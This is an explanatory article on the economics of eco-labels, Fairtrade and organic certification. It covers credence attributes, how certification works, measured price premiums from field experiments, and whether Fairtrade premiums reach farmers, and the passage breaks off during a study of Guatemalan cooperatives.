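# Eco-labels, fair-trade and organic certification: selling attributes that buyers cannot verify

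## Attributes buyers cannot check, and what a label does

Sellers print eco-labels, fair-trade marks and organic seals on coffee, timber, fish, eggs and many other goods to show how the products were grown, made or traded. Most of these labels depend on certification, in which an inspector checks a farm, forest or factory against a written list of requirements, and only producers who pass may use the label. Economists study these labels because they let sellers sell a quality that buyers cannot see in the shop and will not notice at home.

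A buyer can see the price of a bag of coffee, its weight and whether the beans are whole or ground. To find out how it tastes, the buyer has to brew a cup. But no matter how many bags they drink, they won't learn whether the farmer sprayed the bushes or how much the farmer got for the crop.

Economists call a quality the buyer can check before buying, such as price or colour, a search attribute. An experience attribute is one the buyer learns by using the product, such as taste. Phillip Nelson drew that distinction in 1970, and *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence attributes, which stay hidden even after use, so the buyer has to take them on trust. Economists often apply these terms to whole goods, with clothes as the stock example of a search good and wine of an experience good. But most products have a mix of attributes, and the coffee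 has all three kinds.

"Credence good" has a second meaning. Darby and Karni's own typical example was the repair trade, as *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out. A car owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. Labels address a different problem, that of a coffee buyer who knows what she wants but never finds out whether she got it.

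### What a laboratory can find

Other people can test for some of the attributes that buyers cannot check. If a farmer used a forbidden pesticide, some of it may still be on the coffee beans, and a consumer group or a rival firm can buy a bag and send it to a laboratory. But no laboratory test can show how much the farmer was paid, because pay does not change the bean.

Jahn, Schramm and Spiller (2004), in *The Quality of Audits*, use the term Potemkin attribute, after the sham villages of Russian legend, for a quality that leaves no trace in the product, so that only someone with inside access to its production can check it. Their examples are organic farming, geographical origin and animal welfare. They class Potemkin attributes separately from credence attributes, but it is simpler to treat them as a kind of credence attribute, since the buyer cannot check either after use. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp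 and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, draw the line slightly differently, counting an attribute as credence if outsiders can detect it after many observations and as Potemkin if they can never detect it without inside information.

Testing can only partly verify that food is organic. Certifiers in the United States test a share of products each year for prohibited pesticides, as MPR News reported in *Can you trust that organic label on imported food?* (2014). A bad result can expose a cheat, but a clean one proves much less, because the farmer may have sprayed early in the season or used a synthetic fertiliser that the test does not look for. "Organic" describes what happened in the field over months or years, and Allegra Laboratory's *Is it really organic?* points out that this does not show in the land or the produce in any tangible way. Certifiers therefore rely on paperwork and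 visits.

### Why buying again does not help

Buyers can punish a seller who cheats them on an experience attribute. Suppose a roaster fills its bags with stale beans to save money. The buyer tastes the coffee and picks another brand the next week, and the roaster loses the profit on every bag that customer would have bought over the following years. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes brand names as a means of retaliation, because a disappointed customer buys less in future and the seller knows it. The threat of losing repeat purchases therefore removes much of the need for an inspector.

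If the same roaster promises that its farmers are well paid but underpays them, the coffee tastes the same as before and the satisfied customer comes back. The customer learns no more about the farmers' pay from the tenth bag than from the first. The threat of losing customers cannot make the roaster keep this promise, because customers do not notice when it is broken.

A famous brand does not solve this. Bonroy and Constantatos (2014), in *On the Economics of Labels*, treat a brand name as a kind of label whose owner is also its certifier, which is fine for taste and useless for wages. This is why even firms with well-established names so often go to an outside certifier. Heavy advertising does not solve it either, and the reason is worth spelling out. A seller who spends millions on promoting a claim will lose the value of that money if someone exposes the claim as false, so the spending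 can act as a pledge of honesty. Jahn and colleagues accept that logic for anything a laboratory could catch. With a Potemkin attribute the danger of exposure is slight, and so the pledge is worth little. (Slight, not zero: a former employee may talk, or a journalist may visit the plantation. But those are people with inside access.)

Some experimental evidence on reputation comes from markets for the repair kind of credence good. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, set up laboratory markets with 936 participants. Making sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem had a large effect on how efficiently the market worked, while letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little. Those buyers could at least tell afterwards whether they had got what they needed. A coffee drinker cannot, so a seller's track record is probably even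 less useful to her. Liability doesn't help her much either unless somebody can prove what the farmer got.

### How the honest producer goes out of business

In an invented example, ordinary coffee costs 8 a bag to produce, and buyers value it at 9. Fair coffee, from well-paid farmers, costs 10, and buyers value it at 12 because they care about the farmers. Both are worth producing, but a bag of fair coffee creates 2 of value over its cost and a bag of ordinary coffee creates 1, so fair coffee would sell well if buyers could tell them apart.

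They cannot tell them apart, and anyone may print "fair" on a bag. A producer of ordinary coffee who does so has costs of 8 and can hope for a price of 12. Soon plenty of bags carry the word. Buyers are not stupid, and they start to discount it. If they think half the "fair" bags are genuine, the most they will pay is halfway between 9 and 12, or 10.50. At that price the honest producer earns 0.50 a bag and the cheat earns 2.50. More generally, if buyers believe that a share *q* of the bags is genuine, they will pay up to

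9 + 3*q*

and the honest producer, who needs at least 10, can cover costs only while *q* is a third or more. But *q* does not stay put. At any price the cheat makes 2 more per bag than the honest producer does, so honest producers have a standing reason to cut their farmers' pay and keep the word on the bag. As they do, *q* falls and the price falls with it. It ends at 9, where an honest producer would lose 1 on every bag and leaves. What remains is ordinary coffee at an ordinary price, with a word on it that nobody believes.

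Akerlof made this argument famous with used cars, the bad ones being "lemons" in American slang, and in his version the market collapses completely. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality and a buyer values it at 1.5 times that, so every car ought to sell. But at a price *p* (up to 2), owners will sell only cars they value at *p* or less, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value such a car at three quarters of *p*, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, since the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them and the average falls again. Nobody trades at any price. The coffee market escapes total collapse only because ordinary coffee is still worth more than it costs.

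On this account, the cost of dishonesty includes both what cheated buyers lose and the honest business that never takes place. In the example, that lost business is the extra 1 of value on each bag that would have been fair.

The story about cars doesn't fully carry over to coffee. The owner of a lemon eventually finds out, and other buyers hear about it. Coffee drinkers don't find out by drinking the coffee, so they will stop believing the claims only if they reason their way to suspicion or read about a scandal. If they stay trusting, the price stays at 12, the cheat earns 4 a bag to the honest producer's 2, and buyers keep paying 12 for coffee they would value at 9 if they knew the truth. The honest producer then survives as long as he resists the temptation to cheat too. False claims can therefore do harm either by destroying the market or by letting it continue while buyers are cheated.

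### What a label changes, and what it moves

Suppose that an inspector whom buyers trust visits the farms, and that only producers who pay their farmers properly may print a certain logo. A buyer can look for the logo in a second, at no cost. The logo turns a credence attribute into a search attribute, one she can check before paying, like the weight. Fair coffee can again sell for up to 12. As long as inspection adds less than 1 to the cost of a bag, fair coffee still creates more value than ordinary coffee.

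Sheldon (2016), in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*, describes a more formal model with a similar result. Firms must pay a fixed cost to enter the market. When buyers cannot judge quality, a single firm enters and sells the low-quality good at a monopoly price. A second firm stays out because it could only offer the same good, and neither firm would survive the resulting price war. A label lets the second firm enter with a high-quality good, which gives buyers a choice and lowers prices through competition.

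That good outcome depends on the entry cost. Sheldon, following Bonroy and Constantatos, notes that without this cost, two firms sell whether or not there is a label. A label gives each firm its own segment, so both can charge more than when their goods look identical and they undercut each other. This better information leaves the poorest buyers worse off, because they pay more for low quality and lose the even chance they had of getting the better product at a low price.

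A label shifts the buyer's trust from the roaster to the inspector, about whom she probably knows less. *Zur Glaubwürdigkeit von Zertifizierungssystemen* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2003), a German paper on the credibility of certification, calls the label itself a Potemkin good for consumers who can hardly judge the criteria or the quality of the inspections. The label still helps, because an inspector can walk round the farm and read the accounts, one visit covers thousands of bags, and a buyer can more easily form a view of one certifier than of every roaster on the shelf. How far the inspector deserves her trust depends a lot on who pays him.

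Even a diligent inspector sees only part of what happens on a farm, because farming continues after the visit ends. Van der Kamp, in *Inferring the Unknown*, studied how certifiers of organic farms in Britain work and found that the process itself left gaps in their knowledge, creating uncertainty they could not resolve.

A logo also conveys very little, by design. Measuring exactly how good every product is would be expensive, and shoppers would find the results hard to interpret, so most schemes set a threshold and certify only that a product reaches it. Bonroy and Constantatos contrast this kind of seal, known in international standard-setting as a Type I label, with Type III labels, which list measured amounts, such as grams of fat. Coffee that barely meets the requirements carries the same pass-or-fail seal as coffee that far exceeds them. A producer gains nothing more from the logo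 by exceeding the threshold, so the level at which it is set matters a great deal. Products below the threshold can still be sold without the label, whereas a legal minimum standard would drive them off the market.

### From standard to logo

Labels work in much the same way for coffee as for timber. Each starts with a *standard*, the written requirements that a product or producer must meet. The National Research Council's *Certifiably Sustainable?* (2010) defines the term broadly to include criteria for how firms make a product as well as for the product itself. For these labels, the criteria for production usually matter most. A standard for fair coffee might set a minimum price per pound and forbid child labour. The body that writes the standard and owns the logo is the *scheme owner*.

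A coffee cooperative that wants the logo applies to a *certifier*, the body that inspects producers and decides whether they meet the standard. Inspectors visit the cooperative, check its books and may take samples. The cooperative then receives either a certificate or a list of problems to fix, and further inspections follow at intervals. The system needs competent inspectors and penalties for rule-breakers. *Nachhaltigkeitsstandards und Zertifizierungssysteme*, a guide to sustainability schemes from Germany's Thünen research institute, calls for regular auditor training and clearly defined procedures.

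Certifiers are themselves supposed to be checked through *accreditation*, in which a higher body examines and licenses them. In the food schemes that Jahn and colleagues examined in 2004, this was largely a formality. The accrediting body checked that a certifier was able to inspect properly, but did not supervise the inspections. Some schemes therefore added monitoring by the scheme owner or a public authority. In American organic certification, this is done by the National Organic Program, the federal office in charge. One of its officials told Modern Farmer in *Can You Trust the Organic Food Label?* (2023) that the program's staff observe certifiers' inspections as well as reviewing their systems.

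So far the inspector has seen only the farm. Before the coffee reaches the buyer, the beans may pass through a mill, an exporter, an importer and a roaster, and at any of these stops someone could mix in ordinary beans without anyone being able to see the difference. The *chain of custody* is the set of records that links the labelled product to its certified source. Each firm records how much certified coffee came in and how much went out, and an auditor can compare the figures. Certification aims to make any product traceable from the shop shelf back to its field, and one organic industry representative assured MPR News that it could. Finally, the roaster gets permission to print the logo.

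Three schemes serve as the main examples. *Organic* certification covers farming methods, and its main requirement is that farmers avoid most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers. The European Union launched its system in 1992, drawing on guidelines that organic farming organisations had written. The United States runs its own through the Department of Agriculture.

*Fairtrade* certification covers the terms on which farmers sell. For coffee, buyers pay the farmers' organisation at least a set minimum price plus an extra sum, and the organisation's members decide together how to spend the extra. Early national Fairtrade labels included Max Havelaar in the Netherlands and TransFair in Germany.

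The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) sets standards for managing forests and for tracking the wood and paper from them. It dates from 1993, and environmental groups including Greenpeace and the World Wildlife Fund helped design it, according to 360info.

### Who stands behind a label

Almost anyone can put a green leaf on a bag, so it helps to know who wrote the rules for using it. At one end of the range, sellers set their own. A roaster that prints "ethically sourced" on its coffee decides what the phrase means, judges whether the coffee qualifies, and benefits from the claim. The claim may be true, but buyers cannot tell, so the example of the coffee at 9 and 12 applies in full.

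An industry label binds more than one firm to a standard agreed on by producers or retailers, often with outside inspectors to check compliance. Jahn and colleagues' 2003 survey gives two examples: British farmers had the Assured Farm Standard, and the German meat trade had the QS label. Retailers have also written standards for their suppliers that shoppers never see, because they serve only to reassure the supermarket's buying department. Associations of organic farmers also run labels, some of them older than the state's.

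Independent labels come from bodies outside the trade they certify, or from bodies in which outsiders have substantial influence. Jahn and colleagues place the FSC, the Marine Stewardship Council for fish and the fair-trade labels in this group because their main supporters are environmental, consumer and development groups. The law sets the standard for a state label, as with organic food in the European Union, and a seller who uses the protected word without a certificate is breaking the law.

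A label's sponsor matters because sponsors want different things. Jahn and colleagues assume in their 2004 analysis that the scheme owner wants inspections to be as strict as possible, but they concede that this is not always so in practice, since farming interests, for example, may outweigh those of consumers. An industry body has to keep its members happy. An environmental group may want a standard so demanding that few producers can meet it, and a ministry may have to please both farmers and shoppers. Where several sponsors offer labels for the same product, producers can choose among them.

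The owner of a label does not necessarily do the inspections, however. Governments could send their own officials, but Jahn and colleagues found that by 2003 they mostly left inspections to private certifiers, whom they supervised. The United States uses this system for organic food, and the inspected companies pay the certifiers' fees.

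## What buyers pay for a certified claim

In the invented coffee market, buyers valued a fair bag at 3 more than an ordinary one. Real buyers may value it at much less, or at nothing, and then selling under a label could not cover the cost of inspection and better pay. The usual measure of what buyers will pay for a label is the *price premium*, which is how much more a labelled product sells for than an otherwise similar unlabelled one.

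Researchers can ask people what they would pay, compare shop prices, or randomly vary labels or prices and measure sales. Asking is the cheapest method and gives the most optimistic estimates. In a 1999 survey by the Program on International Policy Attitudes, 76% of respondents said they would pay $25 for a $20 garment if it were certified as not made in a sweatshop. In a 2006 survey, over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound more for Fair Trade coffee, about 16% above the average price, and more than half said they would pay at least an extra dollar. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, contrast both surveys with Fair Trade coffee's share of the American retail coffee market, which was a little over 3% by 2009.

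### Prices and sales in the shops

Organic food carries large premiums. The prices below are average advertised prices at US supermarkets, from the USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *Organic Grocery Store Dairy Feature Overview* (July 10, 2026).

| Product | Organic | Conventional | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk, half gallon | $4.18 | $1.85 | 126% |
| Yogurt, 32 oz | $5.82 | $2.88 | 102% |
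| Sliced cheese, 6–8 oz | $5.44 | $2.52 | 116% |
| Ice cream, 14–16 oz | $6.61 | $3.52 | 88% |

Advertised prices vary with which products shops are promoting. The organic ice cream had gone up by $1.87 since the previous survey. For fresh produce, the financial services firm LendingTree found an average organic premium of 59% in 2026, up from 52.6% the year before (FreshFruitPortal, *US organic price gap climbs up to 59 percent in 2026*, 2026).

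Premiums also differed widely between products. In 2010, the organic premium was 7% for fresh spinach and 60% for salad mix, according to USDA figures. The premium on organic eggs varied between 66% and 173% from 2004 to 2010. Milk has long had one of the highest premiums. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Investigating Retail Price Premiums for Organic Foods* gives about 109% for skim milk in 2005–06, compared with 15% for onions and carrots.

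Fair Trade coffee, by contrast, often costs the shopper nothing extra. The grocery chain that worked with Hainmueller and colleagues priced its Fair Trade coffees the same as similar uncertified ones, and this seems to have been common among large American coffee retailers at the time. The raw beans make up so little of the retail price that a shop can absorb the extra cost of certified beans.

It is therefore hard to tell from prices how much buyers value a certified claim. Whether a shopper buys the organic milk at $4.18 shows only whether they value the difference at $2.33 or more, not how much more or less. If labelled coffee costs the same as unlabelled coffee, the premium is zero even if half the customers would pay another dollar for the label. The difference that buyers value may also have little to do with farming methods. Natural Newsdesk's *US organic sales grew at double the rate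 of non-organic in 2026* (2026) links the growth in organic dairy and eggs to shoppers who want nutrient-dense food. Those shoppers are paying for what they believe the food does for their own health, perhaps more than for how it is produced.

Enough people pay these prices to support a large market. World retail sales of organic food and drink came to 145.0 billion euros in 2024, according to *Global organic market hits all-time high in 2024* (2026), a release from the organic farming research institute FiBL. The United States accounted for 60.4 billion euros of that, Germany for 17 billion and China for 15.5 billion. More recent American totals vary a little. Natural Newsdesk reports $76.6 billion, while Vegetable Growers News' *Fresh produce powers growth in $80 billion U.S. organic segment* (2026) reports just under $80 billion for 2025, up 6.8% in a year when retail sales as a whole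 grew by 3.4%. But most food sold in every country is still conventional. Switzerland has the highest organic share in the world, at 12.3% of food sales.

Fairtrade is much smaller. German shoppers spent 2.9 billion euros on Fairtrade products in 2024, as Yumda's *Sales of Fairtrade products rise to 2.9 billion euros* (2025) reported. Swiss sales reached 1,075 million francs in 2025, or 119 francs a head, according to the Swiss labelling organisation Fairtrade Max Havelaar, and American sales passed $1 billion in the year to March 2025, according to Comunicaffe (2026). Worldwide, producers sold 1.5 million tonnes of Fairtrade goods in 2024 and earned 201.6 million euros in what Fairtrade International calls the Fairtrade Premium. (That is the extra sum for the producers' organisations, not the price premium in the shop.)

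Market share is also a poor guide to demand. In Belgium in 2025, 22.7% of chocolate bars and 20.2% of bananas carried the Fairtrade label, but only 4.1% of coffee did, according to The Brussels Times' *One in five bananas sold in Belgium now carries Fairtrade label* (2026). Much of the difference is probably due to what supermarkets choose to stock and at what price, rather than to Belgians caring five times as much about banana growers as about coffee growers.

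### A coffee trial in 26 stores

To separate buyers' choices from shops' choices, an experiment has to change the label and keep everything else the same. Hainmueller and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2008 and 2009 in 26 New England stores of a major American grocery chain. They used the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, a French roast at $11.99 a pound and a blend at $10.99, which customers scooped from self-service bins. Both were genuinely certified, and no other coffee in the bins was.

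In the first experiment, the researchers removed all other mentions of Fair Trade from the bulk coffee section and put a two-inch label on the bins. Some stores got a Fair Trade label, and the others got a placebo of the same size and colour that carried only the supplier's brand name, which customers could already read on the bin. A new sticker may sell coffee simply by catching the eye, so comparing the Fair Trade label with a bare bin would not have separated the effect of the message from the effect of having a sticker.

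They also used a crossover design. They paired stores with similar sales and neighbourhoods, and randomly chose which store in each pair began with the Fair Trade label. After four weeks, the stores swapped labels for another four. Each store thus served as its own comparison, and a cold week that raised coffee sales everywhere would have raised them equally under both labels. If customers remembered the first label after the swap, sales under the two labels would have been more alike than they otherwise would have been, so the true effect might be somewhat larger than the measured one.

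Combined sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label than with the placebo. The rise was about 13% for the blend and 8% for the French roast, though the second figure is less certain. The placebo does not seem to have put customers off, since stores that began with it sold about as much as they had before the experiment. Some of the extra sales came from customers who would otherwise have bought a darker French roast in a neighbouring bin, sales of which fell by about 9%. Sales of all bulk coffee rose by 1.6%, too little to distinguish from chance, so at least part of the label's effect was to move customers from one bin to another.

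This shows that shoppers like Fair Trade coffee when it costs them nothing extra. In the second experiment, stores raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound, about 8% for the French roast and 9% for the blend, for four weeks under a sign reading "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" For another four weeks, they kept the usual price under a sign that asked customers to support Fair Trade.

Economists describe the response to a price change by its *elasticity*:

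elasticity = percentage change in quantity sold ÷ percentage change in price

An elasticity of −2 means that a 1% price rise cuts sales by about 2%. When elasticity is below −1, a price rise cuts sales enough to reduce the shop's revenue.

Sales of the blend fell by about 30%, an elasticity of −3.32. Sales of the French roast were about 2% higher at the higher price, an elasticity of 0.28, but this estimate is too imprecise to show that its buyers ignore price. The 90% interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from −1.55 to 2.12, so an 8% price rise could mean anything from a 13% fall in sales to an 18% increase.

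Even the bottom of that range is a mild response for this chain. Hainmueller and colleagues estimated from two years of ordinary sales records that its bulk coffees normally had elasticities near −4, at which the French roast would have lost about a third of its sales. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the records come from week-long price cuts, when customers may stock up, while the experiment raised prices. The researchers thought stocking up was a minor problem, because the chain ran promotions often and roasted coffee goes stale. If they are right, most of the French roast's customers were willing to pay an extra dollar for Fair Trade. Another sign of this is that the darker French roast gained no customers, even though it was now a dollar cheaper than its neighbour.

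There is little evidence that the label made the blend's customers any less sensitive to price. The blend kept about 70% of its sales at the higher price, but at an elasticity of −4 it would have kept about 64% with no Fair Trade message, and the interval around its measured elasticity (−4.26 to −2.38) includes −4. The extra dollar also meant the blend was no longer one of the two cheapest coffees in the bins. Sales of the other, a Colombian still at $10.99, rose by nearly 16%, although that estimate is very imprecise.

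The two coffees thus seem to have attracted different people, and the French roast had about twice the sales. It is unclear how far this holds elsewhere. The chain was fairly expensive and known for supporting organic farming and social causes. Of the shoppers surveyed in its stores, 90% knew what the Fair Trade label stood for, whereas slightly earlier national surveys had found that only 23% to 39% of Americans recognised it. On the other hand, the researchers raised prices during a deep recession, which should have made customers more reluctant to pay extra.

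### Suits, auctions and tuna

Clothes shoppers showed a similar split between more expensive and cheaper goods. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, tested signs in 111 Banana Republic outlet stores for four weeks in 2010. Some stores displayed a sign about fair and safe working conditions beside three products, some displayed a sign about fashion, and some displayed no sign. Prices were the same in all stores. The fairness sign raised sales of a $130 women's linen suit by about 14% (90% interval 2% to 26%), and the fashion sign had no clear effect. Neither sign made a detectable difference to sales of $18 yoga pants or $12 T-shirts.

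The result for the suits is weak evidence on its own. If the fairness sign had no effect, chance would still produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. The trial also made six comparisons, testing two signs against no sign for each of three products. If neither sign had an effect and the comparisons were independent, which is only roughly true, chance would produce at least one result that strong about 30% of the time. The agreement with the coffee trial makes the result more believable.

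Neither trial shows what buyers would offer if they could name their own price. Hiscox, Broukhim and Litwin ran 130 pairs of eBay auctions between 2007 and 2009 for another paper titled *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*. In each pair, the same seller offered two identical lots of three one-pound bags of coffee at the same time. One lot had the Fair Trade logo and a line of explanation, and the other had a logo that read "Premium Coffee". Winning bids averaged $9.60 with the Fair Trade logo and $8.28 without it.

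That is a premium of 16%, but the paper's headline figure is 23%. Both are correct, but the higher figure is an average of each pair's percentage premium, which gives cheap lots a large influence. Suppose the labelled and unlabelled lots sell for $2 and $1 in one pair, and for $10 each in another. The average premium is 50%, though the labelled lots together cost only 9% more. Buyers also paid postage, and including it lowers the eBay premium to about 8%. The premium was $1.32 for three pounds, or 44 cents a pound.

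An auction price depends on the bidders willing to pay the most, so 44 cents is not what the average coffee drinker would pay. The premium was also inconsistent, with the Fair Trade lot selling for more in 62% of the pairs. During the 2009 recession, the average premium was 25%, compared with 22% before, but the Fair Trade lot sold for more in only 48% of pairs.

In all these trials the labelled product competed with unlabelled ones, but in the United States almost all tuna switched to a label at about the same time. Fishing boats in the eastern tropical Pacific used to find yellowfin tuna by looking for the dolphins that swam with them, then set their nets around both. After national television showed a film of dying dolphins, the three largest canners announced in April 1990 that they would sell only "dolphin-safe" tuna, and the rest soon followed.

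Teisl, Roe and Hicks (2002), in *Can Eco-Labels Tune a Market?*, used checkout data from 3,000 supermarkets to track tuna's share of spending on canned and other long-life meat and fish. Film of dolphins dying in tuna nets had reduced that share. The dolphin-safe label restored some of it over about a year and a half, perhaps because shoppers took time to notice or believe the label. By December 1995, tuna's share was roughly 1% higher than the researchers estimated it would have been without the label. This slowed a long decline in tuna's share but did not reverse it. They estimated that the label was worth $6 million to $15 million a year to American tuna buyers, or about a cent per household per month.

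Virtually every can carried the label after 1990, so Teisl and colleagues could compare labelled tuna only with tuna sold in earlier years. They allowed for prices, advertising and press coverage, but they could not say what would have happened if the canners had changed their fishing and announced it without labelling the cans. Two earlier studies using data from shorter periods had found no effect of the label. Later scanner data on American tuna, in *Will American consumers pay more for eco-friendly labeled canned tuna?* (2017), show that demand varies with the species, the fishing gear and whether the shop is a natural-food store or an ordinary supermarket.

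### Why survey answers run higher

These premiums are well below what people say in surveys that they would pay. More than half of coffee buyers said they would pay an extra dollar a pound, but on eBay even winning bidders paid an average of only 44 cents extra, and buyers of the cheaper coffee in New England reacted to a dollar increase much as they would have without the label. Hainmueller and Hiscox attribute the gap mainly to the interview, because respondents don't have to spend anything when they say yes and find it unpleasant to say no to a stranger who has just mentioned sweatshops.

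People may also answer a survey honestly and still not pay the premium in a shop. They focus on the farmer or factory worker when they answer the question, whereas a shopper has to notice a small label among dozens of packets. The question usually offers two products that differ only in certification, but a shop may have a third one on sale. A survey can also stipulate that a garment is certified, while a shopper who would willingly pay $5 to avoid sweatshops may pass it by because she doesn't trust the sign.

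Sales of labelled goods don't always fall when their price rises. Hainmueller and Hiscox describe an earlier department-store test with two racks of identical socks, one of them labelled as coming from good working conditions. At equal prices, only 43% of buyers took the labelled socks, fewer than one would expect if three quarters of people would pay extra for them. About 25% still took them when they cost more. In another test, in New York, sales of towels and candles with a fair-labour label went up when the shop raised their prices by 10% to 20%. Neither test could rule out other explanations, and customers may have taken the higher price as a sign of better towels.

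The experiments suggest that a fair number of shoppers prefer the labelled product at the same price, and that a smaller group will pay about 8% more for it. In a 2010 study by the Hartman Group, a market research company, many consumers were unwilling to pay more than 30% extra for organic food, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Organic milk can still sell at a 126% premium because sellers need only the minority of customers who are willing to pay it.

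### What a premium proves

In the invented coffee market, buyers would pay up to 3*q* extra for a "fair" bag. For any credence attribute, the most a buyer will pay extra is roughly

*q* × *v*

where *q* is how likely she thinks it is that the claim is true and *v* is what she would pay if she were certain. A premium of 1.50 may come from someone who values fair pay at 3 and half believes the label, or from someone who values it at 1.50 and believes the label completely. The price alone can't tell them apart. Nor does the formula contain the share of bags that really are genuine. That share affects the premium only if buyers somehow learn about it.

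All the beans in the coffee experiments were Fair Trade certified, whichever label they carried. The eBay bidders who paid more for the Fair Trade logo got the same coffee as those who won the "Premium Coffee" lots, so the extra $1.32 bought them only information. They would presumably have bid the same if that information had been false.

The sign beside the linen suits carried a claim by Gap, the owner of Banana Republic, not a certificate. The suits came from factories audited against Gap's own code of conduct, so the claim may well have been accurate, but no independent body vouched for it and sales still rose. Hainmueller and Hiscox expected an outside seal to work better, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Neither did the coffee or eBay trials, which compared a Fair Trade label with no claim about fairness. A trial of how much more buyers will pay for *certified* fairness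 than for merely asserted fairness would need both kinds of sign on the same product.

Paying more for a true claim can still achieve little. Virtually all canned tuna in Britain was labelled dolphin-safe too, according to Brown, but almost all of it was skipjack, a species not implicated in the dolphin deaths that caused the American outcry. A British shopper who paid more for the label would have shown that she cared about dolphins but protected very few of them.

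A premium also measures the reward for cheating. At the July 2026 prices, anyone who passed off a half gallon of ordinary milk as organic could have gained up to $2.33, and that sum grows as buyers care more.

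## Whether the premium delivers what the label promises

Someone who pays extra for a labelled product usually hopes for a result, such as a better-off farmer or a forest left standing. The certifier checks only whether the producer followed the standard. The shopper has to trust that following the standard produces the result, and that the result would not have happened anyway.

Even on an honestly certified farm, the required practice may not produce the intended benefit, or certification may not change what the farmer does. A standard might ban a pesticide to protect songbirds, and every farm might comply, but the birds could keep declining because the hedges have gone. A coffee grower who has never sprayed her bushes because she can't afford to might also be certified. Her label would be accurate, but certification would not have made the stream below her farm any cleaner.

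Economists call a benefit *additional* if it would not have occurred without the scheme. Suppose 100 farms of equal size carry a label, and 70 met its standard before they joined. All 100 comply, but the label changed practices on only 30. If buyers pay an extra 10 cents a pound, they pay about 33 cents for each pound grown differently because of the label.

Farms that already comply have the least to give up by joining, so labels tend to attract them. Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022), in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, found this pattern in interviews with four certified coffee cooperatives in Costa Rica. Many cooperatives there run farm-supply shops, and those that earned more from selling pesticides banned under Fairtrade rules were less likely to certify. Farmers who already believed in environmentally responsible methods were more likely to join. In a simple comparison of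 certified and uncertified farms, differences that existed before certification would therefore look like effects of the label.

A premium paid to a grower who never sprayed pesticides does very little for a buyer who wants a cleaner stream, because she had no spraying to stop. It may still keep her from starting once she can afford to, and some buyers only want to avoid paying for harm themselves.

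### The Fairtrade price at two market prices

Fairtrade is easier to test than most labels because much of what it promises is money. For ordinary washed arabica, the main type of Fairtrade coffee, contracts signed since 1 December 2026 carry a minimum price of $2.00 a pound, up from $1.80, according to Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Minimum Price for Coffee* (2026). If the market price is higher, the buyer pays the market price. The buyer also pays the Fairtrade Premium of $0.20 a pound in either case, so the total is

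the higher of the market price and $2.00, plus $0.20

Arabica futures stood at $2.685 a pound in late November (Weston, 2026, *Arabica Reprices Record Brazilian Supply as Certified Stocks Hit a 27-Year Low*). The table compares that price with a hypothetical slump to $1.40 and omits the adjustments that real contracts make for quality and origin.

| Per pound | Market at $1.40 | Market at $2.685 |
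|---|---|---|
| Price of the coffee | $2.00 | $2.685 |
| Fairtrade Premium | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total paid | $2.20 | $2.885 |
| Gain over the market | $0.80 | $0.20 |

The minimum price works like insurance. It was above the New York market price 53% of the time from 2011 through 2022, according to Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Coffee* (2025). The market has not fallen below $2.00 since March 2024, so at present the cooperative gains only the 20-cent premium.

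These sums apply at the port of export, so the cooperative deducts its processing and transport costs before paying the farmer. The minimum price is meant to cover the cost of producing coffee sustainably, which is less than a family needs for a decent living. Fairtrade International publishes separate, higher reference prices for a living income, but companies don't have to pay them. *Coffee and Sustainability* (Luna and Trottier-Michaud, 2026) gives the average income of an Indonesian coffee-farming family in 2024 as $168 a month, against a living income of $333. That figure covers coffee farmers in general, not just Fairtrade ones, but it suggests that a buyer could follow the price rule and still leave a farmer poor.

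### How new entrants use up the gain

The table applies only to coffee sold on Fairtrade terms. Certification lets a cooperative look for buyers on those terms but does not guarantee that it will find any. The cooperative sells the rest of its coffee on the ordinary market at the ordinary price, even though it has paid to certify that coffee too.

de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, argue that this gap will eat up most of what consumers mean to give. Suppose a cooperative sells a share *s* of its certified coffee as Fairtrade, gains *g* on each pound sold that way, and pays *c* to certify each pound, sold or not. Its net benefit per certified pound is

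*s* × *g* − *c*

While *s* × *g* exceeds *c*, more cooperatives have a reason to join. Shoppers don't drink more Fairtrade coffee just because there is more of it, so each newcomer takes sales from existing members and *s* falls. Cooperatives stop joining when they expect *s* × *g* to equal *c*. If certification costs 3 cents a pound and the gain is 10 cents, the benefit vanishes once members sell only 30% of their coffee as Fairtrade. Doubling the gain to 20 cents would not help for long, because cooperatives would keep joining until members sold only 15% as Fairtrade, and the extra money would be spent on certifying coffee that is sold without the label.

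Very little in the Fairtrade rules prevents this. Any organisation of small farmers that meets the standards can join, however much coffee is already unsold. De Janvry and colleagues cite an estimate that eligible small producers could supply about seven times what the Fairtrade market was buying. The local certifiers also earned a fee for each certification.

If the argument is right, members gain nothing on average over many years, but they should come out ahead when coffee prices slump and lose money when prices are high.

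To test this, de Janvry and colleagues used the records of a large Guatemalan association of about 100 cooperatives from 1997 to 2009, covering 3,764 sales to international buyers. The association often split a single delivery and sold part of it as Fairtrade and part without the label, so the researchers could compare two prices for the same beans, shipped in the same month. Comparing Fairtrade lots with different ordinary lots could mislead, since cooperatives may send their best beans to the buyers who pay most.

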